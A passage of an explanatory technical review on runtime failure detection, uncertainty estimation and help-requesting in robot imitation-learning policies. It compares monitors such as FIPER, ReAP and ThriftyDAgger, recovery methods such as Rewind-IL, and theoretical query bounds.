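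When the robot's starting position changed instead, ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger performed about equally well. The evidence for ConformalDAgger is therefore strongest when experts change their minds, which is a different problem from covariate shift. Its guarantee concerns the expert's actions, not task failure, and Zhao and colleagues manually chose the limit for requesting help. The method also needs the expert's answers, so a robot working alone can't use it.

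### Measures of a good alarm

Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so a monitor that never raises an alarm does not score well just because failures are rare. But the metric does not measure timing, so an alarm at the last step of a failed run counts as much as one halfway through.

Detection time is the fraction of the run that has passed when the first alarm is raised. Römer and colleagues point out in their work on velocity-field disagreement that a monitor can have a low detection time without being useful, either because it raises an alarm immediately on every run or because it raises one on very few runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced timestep-wise accuracy, which combines accuracy and timing. It is calculated like balanced accuracy, except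 that a failure caught at fraction d of the run counts as 1 − d instead of 1.

Suppose a monitor catches eight of ten failures, each 40% of the way through the run, and raises a false alarm in one of ten successful runs. Its balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85, and its timestep-wise accuracy is (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.69. A monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run scores 0.5 on both measures, as does one that never raises an alarm. A monitor that catches every failure with no false alarms, but only at the last step, has a balanced accuracy of 1 and a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.5. The lower score makes sense if the aim is to prevent the failure, but not if a warning at the end would still keep a damaged product from being shipped.

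Detection times from different works are often not comparable. Römer and colleagues average only over the failures that the monitor caught, which gives 0.40 in the example. Liu and colleagues count each missed failure as 1, which gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. Neither average accounts for when the run started to go wrong. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies* mostly relies on three people to mark the onset of each failure, counts an alarm only if it comes at or after that point, and measures the delay. This excludes lucky alarms, but gives no credit for predicting a failure before it is visible.

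### Requiring two warning signs

FIPER (Römer et al., 2025) raises an alarm only when both the observation is unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain, because either sign alone is often harmless.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity by applying random network distillation to the policy's image and state embeddings. It measures uncertainty by sampling a batch of action chunks, sorting the predicted gripper positions at each future moment into bins and computing their entropy. The sum over the chunk is the action-chunk entropy. Suppose eight bins cover sideways positions from −1 to +1. If half of one policy's samples are at each end, the variance is 1 and the entropy is 1 bit. If another policy's samples are spread evenly over the range, the variance is only about 0.33, but the entropy is 3 bits. The second policy is less certain where to move, so entropy ranks the two correctly, while variance ranks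 them in reverse. But high entropy doesn't always mean the policy lacks knowledge, since eight equally good routes would also give 3 bits.

FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so one strange camera image is less likely to raise an alarm. It raises an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds, which preserves the conformal bound. If unfamiliarity crosses its threshold in at most 10% of successful runs, both scores can't cross theirs in more than 10%. ReAP raises an alarm when either of its two scores crosses its threshold, so if each score has a 10% bound, the bound on false alarms rises to 20%.

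Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, with changes such as new object sizes and rope positions. They used 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The numbers below are averages over the five tasks, and the detection times include only failures that were caught.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Detection time | Timestep-wise accuracy |
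|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Action-chunk entropy alone | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Unfamiliarity alone | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

FIPER's accuracy ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing a chair. It raises an alarm only when both signs are present, which mainly reduced false alarms. FIPER caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes, while raising an alarm on either sign, with the same type of threshold, caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes.

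The 35% false-alarm rate is surprising because Römer and colleagues set the thresholds for rates between 1% and 10%. The main reason for the excess is that their best-scoring threshold applies the chosen rate to each time step separately, and they state that their guarantee does not cover this threshold. The guarantee does in principle cover two other types, a constant threshold and one like that of *Foresight*. These flagged 13% and 16% of successes but caught only 59% and 72% of failures. Their false-alarm rates still exceed the target, probably because many test runs had changed conditions.

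The calibration has other weak points. The network that measures unfamiliarity was trained on the same rollouts used to set its threshold, so its scores on them are probably lower than on new successes. Römer and colleagues say the guarantee strictly requires separate data, but report that reusing the rollouts worked well. With ten rollouts instead of 20, the rule explained above gives no finite threshold for false-alarm rates below 9.1%, so most of the rates they tested on the real tasks cannot carry a guarantee. They also chose the window length and threshold type that gave each method its best average result on the test tasks, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic.

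### How the families of monitors compare

Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with monitors from all the main families on the same runs. The monitors that measure uncertainty about actions include STAC, Diff-DAgger and ACCEL. ACCEL derives uncertainty from the path a flow policy takes from noise to action. The table shows results for π0 on LIBERO-10 and for π0.5 on eight tasks from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. A missed failure counts as a detection time of 1. The main results don't list the share of successes flagged, but it equals 2 − 2A − D, where A is the timestep-wise accuracy and D is the detection time.

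| Monitor | Main signal | π0: balanced accuracy | π0: detection time | π0: successes flagged | π0.5: balanced accuracy | π0.5: detection time | π0.5: successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Action doubt | 0.58 | 0.24 | 79% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Diff-DAgger | Action doubt | 0.53 | 0.16 | 93% | 0.56 | 0.31 | 66% |
| ACCEL | Action doubt | 0.78 | 0.52 | 22% | 0.64 | 0.68 | 30% |
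| Random network distillation | Unfamiliarity | 0.87 | 0.41 | 9% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 3% |
| logpZO | Unfamiliarity | 0.86 | 0.45 | 12% | 0.78 | 0.56 | 15% |
| FIPER | Unfamiliarity and action doubt | 0.87 | 0.52 | 12% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 22% |
| SAFE, two-layer version | Past failures | 0.87 | 0.38 | 11% | 0.67 | 0.61 | 22% |
| ReAP | Past failures | 0.87 | 0.40 | 5% | 0.79 | 0.31 | 29% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that monitoring a policy's uncertainty about its actions can give early warnings but is often less accurate, while detecting unfamiliar inputs is often more accurate but slower. The false alarms make the early warnings look less useful. Diff-DAgger was the fastest monitor for π0 because it flagged almost every run, successful or not. Of the three action-uncertainty monitors, only ACCEL raised few false alarms for π0, and its warnings came no earlier than those of the other families.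 These results give little evidence that trouble shows in a policy's actions before it shows in its inputs.

The ranking of monitors also changes with the policy. On the same eight-task benchmark, but with a different policy (Fast-WAM) and a different choice of tasks, the balanced accuracy of the two unfamiliarity detectors fell below 0.6 and Diff-DAgger was among the slowest monitors. ReAP had the best timestep-wise accuracy in all four simulated comparisons, but it was trained on labelled failures from each policy, which the unfamiliarity detectors did not use. On a real robot, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.51 for folding cloth and 0.80 for picking up cubes. An engineer can't safely choose a monitor from average results on other robots.

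The methods differ more clearly in computing time. On one data-centre GPU, π0.5 needed 67 milliseconds to choose its actions. With a monitor added, the total was 67 milliseconds for SAFE, 77 for logpZO, about 224 for STAC and FIPER, and 776 for Diff-DAgger.

### What the usual LIBERO-10 test rewards

Another common test is whether a score computed before the robot moves is higher on tasks where the policy fails more often. In the LIBERO-10 version, the policy starts with demonstrations for only three of the ten tasks. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* shows that this version mainly tests whether the score distinguishes tasks covered by the demonstrations from the rest.

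At the start, the policy almost never succeeded on the seven tasks without demonstrations. Each task's demonstration count alone gave a rank correlation of 0.94 with failure. Differences between tasks explained 71% to 76% of the variation in outcomes, while repeatable differences between starting situations within a task explained only 3% to 7%. A score could therefore predict failure very well without distinguishing easy starts from hard ones within a task.

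After ten rounds of randomly chosen demonstrations, every task had some coverage, and failures were harder to predict from the scores. Keller and colleagues tested whether the scores could identify which starts within a task led to failure. Their own decoder head had the best AUROC, 0.61, and velocity-field disagreement reached 0.55. Some of the difficulty comes from the test itself, because about 44% of the variation was between repeated runs from the same start, which no score computed beforehand could have predicted.

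Recognising coverage is still useful, because nobody can count demonstrations for a task that the robot has never seen. But a high correlation on this test is weak evidence that a score will pick out the difficult situations in a familiar task. Keller and colleagues recommend comparing every score with a plain demonstration count, repeating runs from the same start, reporting within-task results separately, and adding changes that are known to affect success. Their criticism applies to scores computed before a run, so it does not directly affect the comparison by Liu and colleagues, whose monitors work during the run.

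In the position paper *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) ask for more than any of these tests measure. They want uncertainty estimates to match observed accuracy even in unfamiliar conditions, whereas a conformal threshold controls only false alarms in familiar ones. They also want the uncertainty to be relevant to the task, so that a new tablecloth raises it less than a slipping cup does. FIPER's second sign is one attempt at this. Finally, they want the estimate to help the robot decide whether to withdraw, ask a person or explore. Accuracy and detection time do not show whether an alarm would have led to a better outcome. In Liu and colleagues' real-robot tests, for example, the system recorded each alarm and the robot carried on.

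## What the system does when it doubts itself

An alarm improves the outcome only if the response to it is better than what the policy would have done. Most commonly, a person takes control, either when they judge it necessary or when the robot signals for help. A robot working alone must respond in another way, such as by switching to a more cautious plan, returning to an earlier position or not starting the task.

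### When a person decides

In DAgger, the expert supplies actions while the learner controls the robot, or while control switches randomly between them from one time step to the next. People do this badly; a driver who turns the wheel and sees no effect, or a delayed one, tends to overcorrect, and the overcorrection becomes training data. *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger), by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, lets the human decide who is in control. The policy drives until the human judges the situation unsafe. The human then takes over, steers back to safety without interruption and returns control by pressing a button. Only the actions from these recoveries, which ordinary demonstrations lack, are added to the training data.

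Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars that the policy had to weave between. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and a behaviour-cloning policy collided once and left the road six times. The reported rates imply that the DAgger and behaviour-cloning policies each drove only about a kilometre, so the difference between HG-DAgger and DAgger means little by itself. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily.

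The system also uses the human's interventions to set a threshold for the policy's doubt, which is measured by how much the members of its ensemble disagree. It records this disagreement each time the human takes over and averages the last quarter of the values, because the later interventions involve a policy more like the finished one. Kelly and colleagues then started the finished policy from simulated situations on either side of the threshold, all within the same range of positions, angles and speeds. The policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above. The rate at which it left the road rose from 0.6 to 12.1 times per kilometre.

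Since the threshold is an average of the doubt levels at which the human took over, many of those takeovers, perhaps about half, must have happened at lower doubt. A robot that asked for help only above the threshold would not have asked in those cases. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to analyse the policy, and suggest that a later system could use it to switch to a more conservative controller. They also warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly enough. The method occupies one person per robot for the whole run, even if nothing goes wrong.

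### When the robot decides

In robot-gated control, the system decides when to hand over control, so the person can do something else until then. EnsembleDAgger and UAIL, whose doubt scores were described earlier, work this way. Three other systems differ mainly in their rules for switching control.

| System | The human takes over when | The robot takes over again when |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The human judges the situation unsafe | The human hands control back |
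| SafeDAgger | A classifier predicts that the robot's action differs too much from the expert's | The classifier predicts that the difference is acceptable |
| LazyDAgger | A classifier predicts that the difference is above a limit | The measured difference is below a second, lower limit |
| ThriftyDAgger | The state is too novel or too risky | The robot's action is close to the human's and the risk is low |

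SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho introduced in 2016, uses the same limit for handing control to the human and for returning it to the system. If the difference between the two actions hovers around that limit, control switches back and forth repeatedly. For example, if the limit is 0.5 and the differences over six steps are 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the human takes over twice, for one step each time, even with a perfect classifier.

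LazyDAgger (2021) keeps the human in control for longer. With a lower limit of 0.2, the human takes over once, at the first step, and hands back control at the sixth, where the difference is 0.1. While the human is supplying actions, the robot can measure the difference directly instead of relying on the classifier. The human is interrupted once instead of twice, but performs five actions instead of two.

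ThriftyDAgger, also from 2021, scores novelty and risk separately, because a policy can succeed in unfamiliar states and fail in familiar ones. For example, an arm about to push a plug into a socket may have hundreds of relevant demonstrations, so an ensemble's members agree on what to do, yet a two-millimetre error makes the attempt fail. ThriftyDAgger measures novelty by the ensemble's disagreement. For risk, it learns to estimate the probability of completing the task from the current state and action, much like the value functions used to predict failure.

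The system requests help if either its novelty score or its risk score is high. Measuring risk separately therefore adds requests in familiar but risky situations without removing unnecessary ones in novel but harmless situations. The engineer limits the total by choosing what share of the time the human should be needed, and the system sets its thresholds to match, using the distribution of its scores. This controls the person's workload, but the system may need help more often than the engineer chose.

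### What an interruption costs

Comparing these rules requires a measure of the human's effort that includes the time lost in taking over. A simple one is

cost = switches × L + human actions

Here a switch is a handover to the human, and L is the time each handover takes, measured in robot actions. Suppose one rule causes 20 switches with two human actions each, and another causes four switches with 20 human actions each. The total burden is 20L + 40 under the first rule and 4L + 80 under the second. The second rule therefore imposes less burden when L exceeds 2.5, even though it requires twice as many human actions.

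For a robot that takes ten actions a second, 2.5 actions take a quarter of a second. Nobody can look up, understand the scene and take the controls that quickly, so with a human expert the four longer interventions are almost certainly better. If the expert is a computer program that responds immediately, L is close to zero and the short interventions are better.

The formula leaves out the time the person spends watching. If a run lasts 500 steps, human-gated control occupies the person for all 500, however few actions they take. The robot-gated rule with four switches takes less of the person's time as long as L is below 105, or about ten seconds at ten actions a second. The formula also leaves out failures. A robot that never asks for help scores zero, so the measure is only useful for comparing systems that complete the task about equally often.

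### Asking only about new states

A system that needs labels only for training can wait until a run is over before asking for them. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, describe such a method:

1. Train a first policy on the demonstrations and let it act. For each state it visits, compute the distance to the fifth-nearest demonstrated state.
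2. Choose a threshold so that a share α of these distances lies above it.
3. Let the current policy act until the episode ends. Then ask the expert for the right action in every visited state whose distance is above the threshold.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the policy and return to step 3 with the same threshold.

The main tests used α values of 0.93 and 0.95, so the system asks about nearly every state at the start. It asks about fewer states later because each answer fills a gap in the data, and the distances shrink while the threshold stays fixed. Recalculating the threshold for each new policy would keep the share of states it asks about at about α and remove most of this reduction.

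The following table shows the total number of questions as a percentage of DAgger's, in three simulated tasks.

| Task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Conformal query control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Pushing a cylinder with an arm | 54.2% | 64.5% | 28.3% |
| Hopping on one leg | 86.2% | 27.6% | 36.7% |

Compared with the better of the two earlier methods, the new one queried the expert 65% less for the pendulum and 48% less for the arm, but 33% more for the hopping robot. The hopping expert usually falls after a few hops, so a state can be close to the expert's data and still lead to a fall. The extra queries may have made training somewhat more reliable, since 24 of 25 runs with the hopping robot reached the expert's level, compared with 22 for ThriftyDAgger. With the arm, all 25 of the new method's runs reached that level, compared with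 17 for ThriftyDAgger.

Every expert in these tests was another trained policy. A person might prefer one batch of questions to many interruptions, but would have to choose actions for isolated states without seeing how the robot responds, which Kelly and colleagues blame for poor labels. Nobody takes over during the episode, so the robot has to be able to fail without doing damage. The conformal calculation gives no strict guarantee here because, as Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge, the policy changes during training and successive states are correlated. Other query rules have proven limits on the number of questions, under their own assumptions.

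### Why stopping is not always safe

If nobody is available to help, the simplest response is to stop. This is usually safe for an arm that hasn't picked anything up, but not for a car in the fast lane with traffic behind it or a robot carrying a table with a person. An arm that stops while holding a pan over a flame may cause a different accident from the one it prevented. Whether stopping is safe depends on the situation, which a doubt score does not measure.

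The alarm may also come too late. Kelly and colleagues note that a car on a clear stretch of road can already be unable to avoid a collision. In the driving tests described below, the researchers checked for a warning four seconds before each crash, an interval based on studies of how quickly drivers react. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers 56 metres in that time.

Even a successful stop may leave the task undone. In *SentryVLA*, Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) tested a monitor that pauses a robot arm when the policy's internal features are far from those in successful runs. They ran the arm near the edge of its workspace, where the unmonitored policy set off the arm's built-in protective stop in 20 of 20 runs. With the monitor, the protective stop went off in only four runs, because the system paused the arm first in the other 16. A pause is gentler than a protective stop, but all 20 monitored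 runs still ended in one or the other.

Unless the system simply stops, it has to compare possible actions and choose one, but the doubt scores discussed so far mostly describe the situation or the one action the policy has proposed. If the members of an ensemble disagree on an unfamiliar mountain road, the correct response could be to brake, steer left or carry on.

The system needs to consider the probability each model gives a plan, as well as how much the models agree. Choosing the plan with the least disagreement does not work, because the models can agree that a plan is bad. If three models each give a plan a probability of 0.01, they agree perfectly that an expert would almost never drive that way.

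### Choosing a plan by its worst score

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, build such a comparison into the planner. Their method, robust imitative planning, trains several models to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path. The car then chooses

y* = the path y with the largest value of min over k of log q_k(y | x)

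Here x is the observation and q_k(y | x) is the likelihood that model k gives to path y. Taking the minimum means that each path is judged by its worst score across the models. The planner starts from an initial path and repeatedly adjusts it to increase this score, with an extra term that favours ending near the destination.

Filos and colleagues illustrate the rule with an unfamiliar scene in which paths A and B lead to an accident and path C is safe.

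| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A car with only model 1 would choose A, and a car with only model 2 would choose B. The worst-score rule selects C, to which no model assigns a very low likelihood. Averaging the logarithms of the scores, a variant that Filos and colleagues also tested, would select C too. The two rules differ if, for example, one path scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 and another scores 0.3 with every model. Averaging selects the first path because the product of its scores is higher (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.049, compared with 0.3³ = 0.027). The worst-score rule selects the second because its lowest score is 0.3 rather than 0.1.

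The models were trained in one simulated town, and the planner was tested on roads with features that the town lacked. The table shows the percentage of trips completed without an accident or traffic violation, from 70, 40 and 50 trials.

| How the planner scores a path | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Several models, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
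| Several models, average | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Several models, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Using several models did not help by itself. When the planner judged each path by its best score, so that a high score from one model was enough for the path to be accepted, it did worse at roundabouts than with a single model. The average and the worst score performed similarly, given reported errors of 6 to 14 percentage points, though the average did better on hills. Using the worst score can make the planner too cautious, since a single badly trained model can rule out every good path.

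The rule also works only if at least one model gives the dangerous path a low score, and the models could all share a mistake because they learned in the same town. Filos and colleagues assume accurate position data, so the method covers doubt about what an expert would do but not about the observation. If a detector registers a pedestrian who isn't there, every model scores the paths against the same false scene.

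A 42% success rate at roundabouts is far too low for a real car. Filos and colleagues therefore add a version that prompts the driver to take over when the models' log-likelihoods for the chosen path vary too much, and retrains on the driver's response. In simulation, where an automatic driver served as the expert, success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. Filos and colleagues warn that retraining can need many demonstrations and can erase what the models learned earlier.

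### Returning to a familiar state

A robot that has missed its grasp can sometimes go back and try again. *Rewind-IL* does this automatically. Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewind-IL*, prepare the robot by having a vision-language model look through videos of the demonstrations for good places to restart, such as the moment just after the gripper closes on an object. The policy's own encoder converts these moments into embeddings, and the system keeps the most typical embedding for each stage of the task. The robot then works as follows:

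1. At every step, compare the current embedding with each stored one. When the similarity to a stored embedding has peaked and failed to improve for 30 steps (one second), treat that checkpoint as passed. Remember the joint positions commanded at the peak.
2. Compare the new action chunk with the plan from one step earlier. Raise an alarm if the squared difference over the moments they share is above a threshold.
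3. After an alarm, move the arm directly back to the joint positions of the latest checkpoint, discard the old plan and start predicting again.

The alarm resembles STAC but compares single plans instead of sampled distributions. Its threshold is set at the top 0.1% of individual time steps in ten successful runs. A looser threshold, at the top 5%, gave a balanced accuracy of only 0.51, because the policy often revises its plan harmlessly between stages of a task. A per-step threshold does not bound false alarms over a whole run, but in tests the alarm caught about 92% of failures and flagged only 2% of successes.

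Zheng and colleagues tested the system on six tasks with a two-armed robot, running each task 20 times per condition. In half of the conditions, an operator interfered, for example by nudging an object or reopening a drawer, until part of the task visibly failed. The table shows average success rates.

| Alarm and response | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Plan comparison, return to checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |
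| FAIL-Detect, return to checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Plan comparison, go back until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |

The point the robot returned to mattered much more than which alarm it used. Going back only until the score fell below the threshold was almost useless, because the robot restarted on the path that had just led to the failure. When it returned to a checkpoint instead, it recovered most of the runs that the operator had disturbed, even with the less accurate alarm.

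In undisturbed runs, the success rate rose from 66.7% to 80.0%, so the system rescued about 40% of the runs that would otherwise have failed. If every failure had led to one new attempt with the original chance of success, the overall rate would have been about 89%. Some failures went unnoticed, and some situations were probably harder than average on the second attempt too.

Returning the arm to a checkpoint does not undo changes to the scene. The method suited the operator's disturbances because the robot could close a reopened drawer or grasp a nudged cup again. A broken glass or spilled drink leaves a scene that resembles no checkpoint. Moving the arm straight back also works only if nothing is in the way. That was true in these tests, and Zheng and colleagues suggest retracing the executed path or using a motion planner where it isn't. They list checking the state of the scene before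 returning as future work.

### Choosing among sampled actions

A diffusion or flow policy can propose several action chunks for the same observation, so the system can pick a better one without moving the robot back. SentryVLA samples ten chunks from the VLA π0. A small network predicts how far each chunk is from what the expert would have done, and the robot uses the one predicted to be closest.

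To train this network, Lyu and colleagues sample chunks for observations in the demonstrations and measure how far each chunk is from the recorded expert actions. The network estimates the 90% point of this distance, the value that the distance should exceed only one time in ten. Its loss is 0.9 per unit of underestimation and 0.1 per unit of overestimation.

Conformal prediction then turns the estimate into a bound by adding the same constant to all ten scores, so it does not change which chunk the system selects. The bound applies to a single sampled chunk, not to the one selected from ten. The system may select a chunk because the network underestimated its distance, so the bound need not hold for the actions the robot carries out.

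On ten simulated LIBERO tasks with 30 runs each, the policy alone succeeded 56% of the time. Choosing one of the ten chunks at random gave 57%, averaging them gave 66%, and using the network's choice gave 73%. Averaging alone achieved more than half of the improvement, which suggests that these tasks usually had only one good way to proceed.

The method could do harm where two different actions are both right. At the fallen branch, left can be coded as −1, straight ahead as 0 and right as +1. If the experts went left and right equally often, the distance from −1 to the expert's action is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so its 90th percentile is 2. The same is true of +1. The distance from 0 is always 1, so driving straight into the branch gets the lowest score, which the method treats as the best. A good flow policy would rarely propose that action, which limits the damage, but the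 proposals nearest the middle would still score best. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the score may penalise valid actions that differ from the demonstrations.

It is also unclear how far the improvement carries over to other tasks. As a failure alarm, the same score had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.89 on the group of tasks used for the success rates, but only 0.48 to 0.64 on three other LIBERO groups. In 720 runs of two tasks on a real arm, with mild changes to the lighting, camera view or clutter, the network's choice beat the unaided policy and did at least about as well as averaging. No scoring method can help if all ten proposals are bad.

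### Act, think or abstain

Some systems choose between several responses according to the kind of doubt. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *Act, Think or Abstain*, add such a choice to a VLA before the robot starts to move:

1. Convert the camera images and the instruction into embeddings and join the two.
2. Measure the distance from the joined embedding to the nearest of three clusters, which they fit mainly to successful runs.
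3. Let a small network turn the distance into one of three decisions: act, think or abstain.
4. If the decision is to think, have the VLA's backbone describe the scene, including where the objects are and what steps the task requires. Add this description to the instruction and repeat the first three steps.
5. Act only if the new decision is to act. Otherwise, abstain.

Extra reasoning takes time, so a robot shouldn't do it before every simple task. Using it only for uncertain cases also lets the robot attempt some tasks that a two-way system would refuse.

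Successful runs provide the training examples for acting, and failed runs provide those for abstaining. There are few natural examples of cases that need thought, so Izzo and colleagues create them by mixing the features of a successful run with those of a failed one:

z = λ × z_success + (1 − λ) × z_failure

λ comes from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. About 41% of the draws are below 0.1 or above 0.9, so many of the "think" examples are nearly identical to an ordinary success or failure. More importantly, the label does not depend on whether thinking would have helped. The network learns to recognise cases that lie between success and failure, which may or may not be the cases where a better description leads to better actions.

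Thinking leaves the image embedding unchanged, so it can affect the decision only through the text. If the instruction was vague, the added detail may well help both the decision and the policy. If the policy has never learned to grasp the object, a fluent description could make the case look more familiar without improving the grasp.

Across two VLAs, the best version reached an F1 score of 87.5%, and it still reached 83% with only 5% of the training data. These scores measure how well the decisions match the labels of the test cases, not how many more tasks the robot completes by pausing to reason.

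The system makes its choice once, at the first time step. Abstaining at that point is about as safe as stopping can be, because the arm is still and holds nothing. But the system cannot account for later events when it chooses, such as a cup slipping out of the gripper, so the robot still needs a monitor and a safe response while it works.

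## Proofs about imitators that ask when unsure

The conformal guarantees described earlier mostly limit false alarms, not mistakes. A stronger guarantee would show that an imitator performs about as well as its demonstrator while asking for help less and less often. Both parts are necessary, because a learner could meet the first alone by always asking and the second alone by never asking. Theorists have proved several results of this kind for idealised learners.

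### Answering accurately or not at all

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a strict version. For each input, the learner must either give an answer within ε of the correct one or output "I don't know", after which it observes the correct answer, possibly with noise. A run fails if it contains a single inaccurate answer, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts. The inputs can arrive in any order, so the guarantee holds under covariate shift.

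If there are finitely many candidate rules and no noise, a simple algorithm achieves this. It keeps every candidate that fits the answers so far, gives an answer if all of them agree, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It is then shown the correct answer, which rules out at least one candidate. With 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, the algorithm outputs "I don't know" at most 999 times and never takes a wrong action.

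A learner that refuses to guess can need far more questions than a guessing learner makes mistakes. Suppose a robot has to learn which of n yes-or-no conditions must hold before it may close its gripper. If it guesses "no" when uncertain and is told when it is wrong, it makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that a learner that may not guess can need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, which is about a million for n = 40. Random behaviour by the demonstrator also adds questions. For a single situation in which the demonstrator chooses between two actions, estimating the probability of one action to within ε, with at most a δ chance of failure, takes up to ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations, or 185 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

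### Saving questions with a simulator

*Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) allows mistakes during training and focuses on asking the expert fewer questions. Its algorithm, RAIL, runs the current policy in a simulator to collect states. A standard active-learning algorithm then picks the states whose labels would be most informative, the expert gives the right action for each, and RAIL trains the next policy on the answers. It repeats this for T rounds, where T is the length of the task.

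Learning from ordinary demonstrations takes on the order of T³/ε expert actions to reduce the extra loss over the whole task to ε. RAIL can need as few as T × log(T³/ε) if the expert is deterministic and the set of candidate policies contains the expert's. For T = 100 and ε = 1, ignoring constants, that is a million expert actions for ordinary demonstrations and about 1,400 for RAIL. In a simulated pole-balancing task, a practical version of RAIL reached the best possible performance after 30 to 35 questions, while learning from ordinary demonstrations took about 100 expert actions to get close. Judah and colleagues also tested Chernova and Veloso's confidence threshold method, which learned quickly but never reached the best performance because its confidence passed the threshold too early and it stopped asking.

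A simulated pole can fall any number of times, so mistakes during training do no harm. The guarantee does not cover a learner that has to get things right the first time.

### Asking with the leftover probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) drop the assumption that the environment can be reset in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator starts with no demonstrations and acts in one endless run. The demonstrator and the environment may both behave randomly, and their behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far. One of their examples is a sales representative, who can't restart the relationship with a client after a bad email.

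The imitator has a list of models of the demonstrator, each of which gives a probability to every action in every situation. Each model has a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. Compute each model's posterior weight, which is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the actions that the demonstrator has chosen so far.
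2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the engineer chooses.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability. With the probability left over, ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

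Suppose the imitator has two models. The first assigns probability 0.9 to going left and 0.1 to going right, and the second assigns 0.2 to left and 0.8 to right. The minima are 0.2 for left and 0.1 for right, which add up to 0.3, so the imitator asks with the remaining probability of 0.7. At the fallen branch, both models might assign 0.5 to each side. The minima then add up to 1, and the imitator never asks. Like the better ensemble scores, the rule responds to disagreement between models, not to variation that they all predict.

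Each time the demonstrator answers "left", the odds in favour of the first model rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If the models start with equal weights and α is 0.01, the second one drops out after four such answers in a row, when its weight has fallen to about 0.002. The imitator then stops asking and goes left 90% of the time.

Taking the minimum also makes the imitator cautious. As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. So if the demonstrator would never take an action, the minimum for that action is zero, and the imitator never takes it by itself.

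### How strong the bounds are

Let w be the prior weight of the true model, A the number of possible actions and θₜ the probability of asking at step t. Cohen and colleagues prove that, over an infinite run,

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12)/α³

Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would never stop asking.

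They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model stays among the kept models forever. In the example with two equally weighted models and α = 0.01, that probability is at least 98%, and the query bound is 2 × 60/0.01³, or 120 million. Making α ten times smaller raises the guaranteed probability to 99.8% but makes the query bound 1,000 times larger.

A further theorem limits bad events. Suppose that if the demonstrator acted throughout, some event would happen within the first t steps with probability p. Let s be the right-hand side of the query bound, and let x be the cube root of t²s/(27p). If the environment and the demonstrator react in the same way to an action whoever chose it, the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays on the list is at most

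t² × s / (3 × ln(x/ln(1 + x)))³

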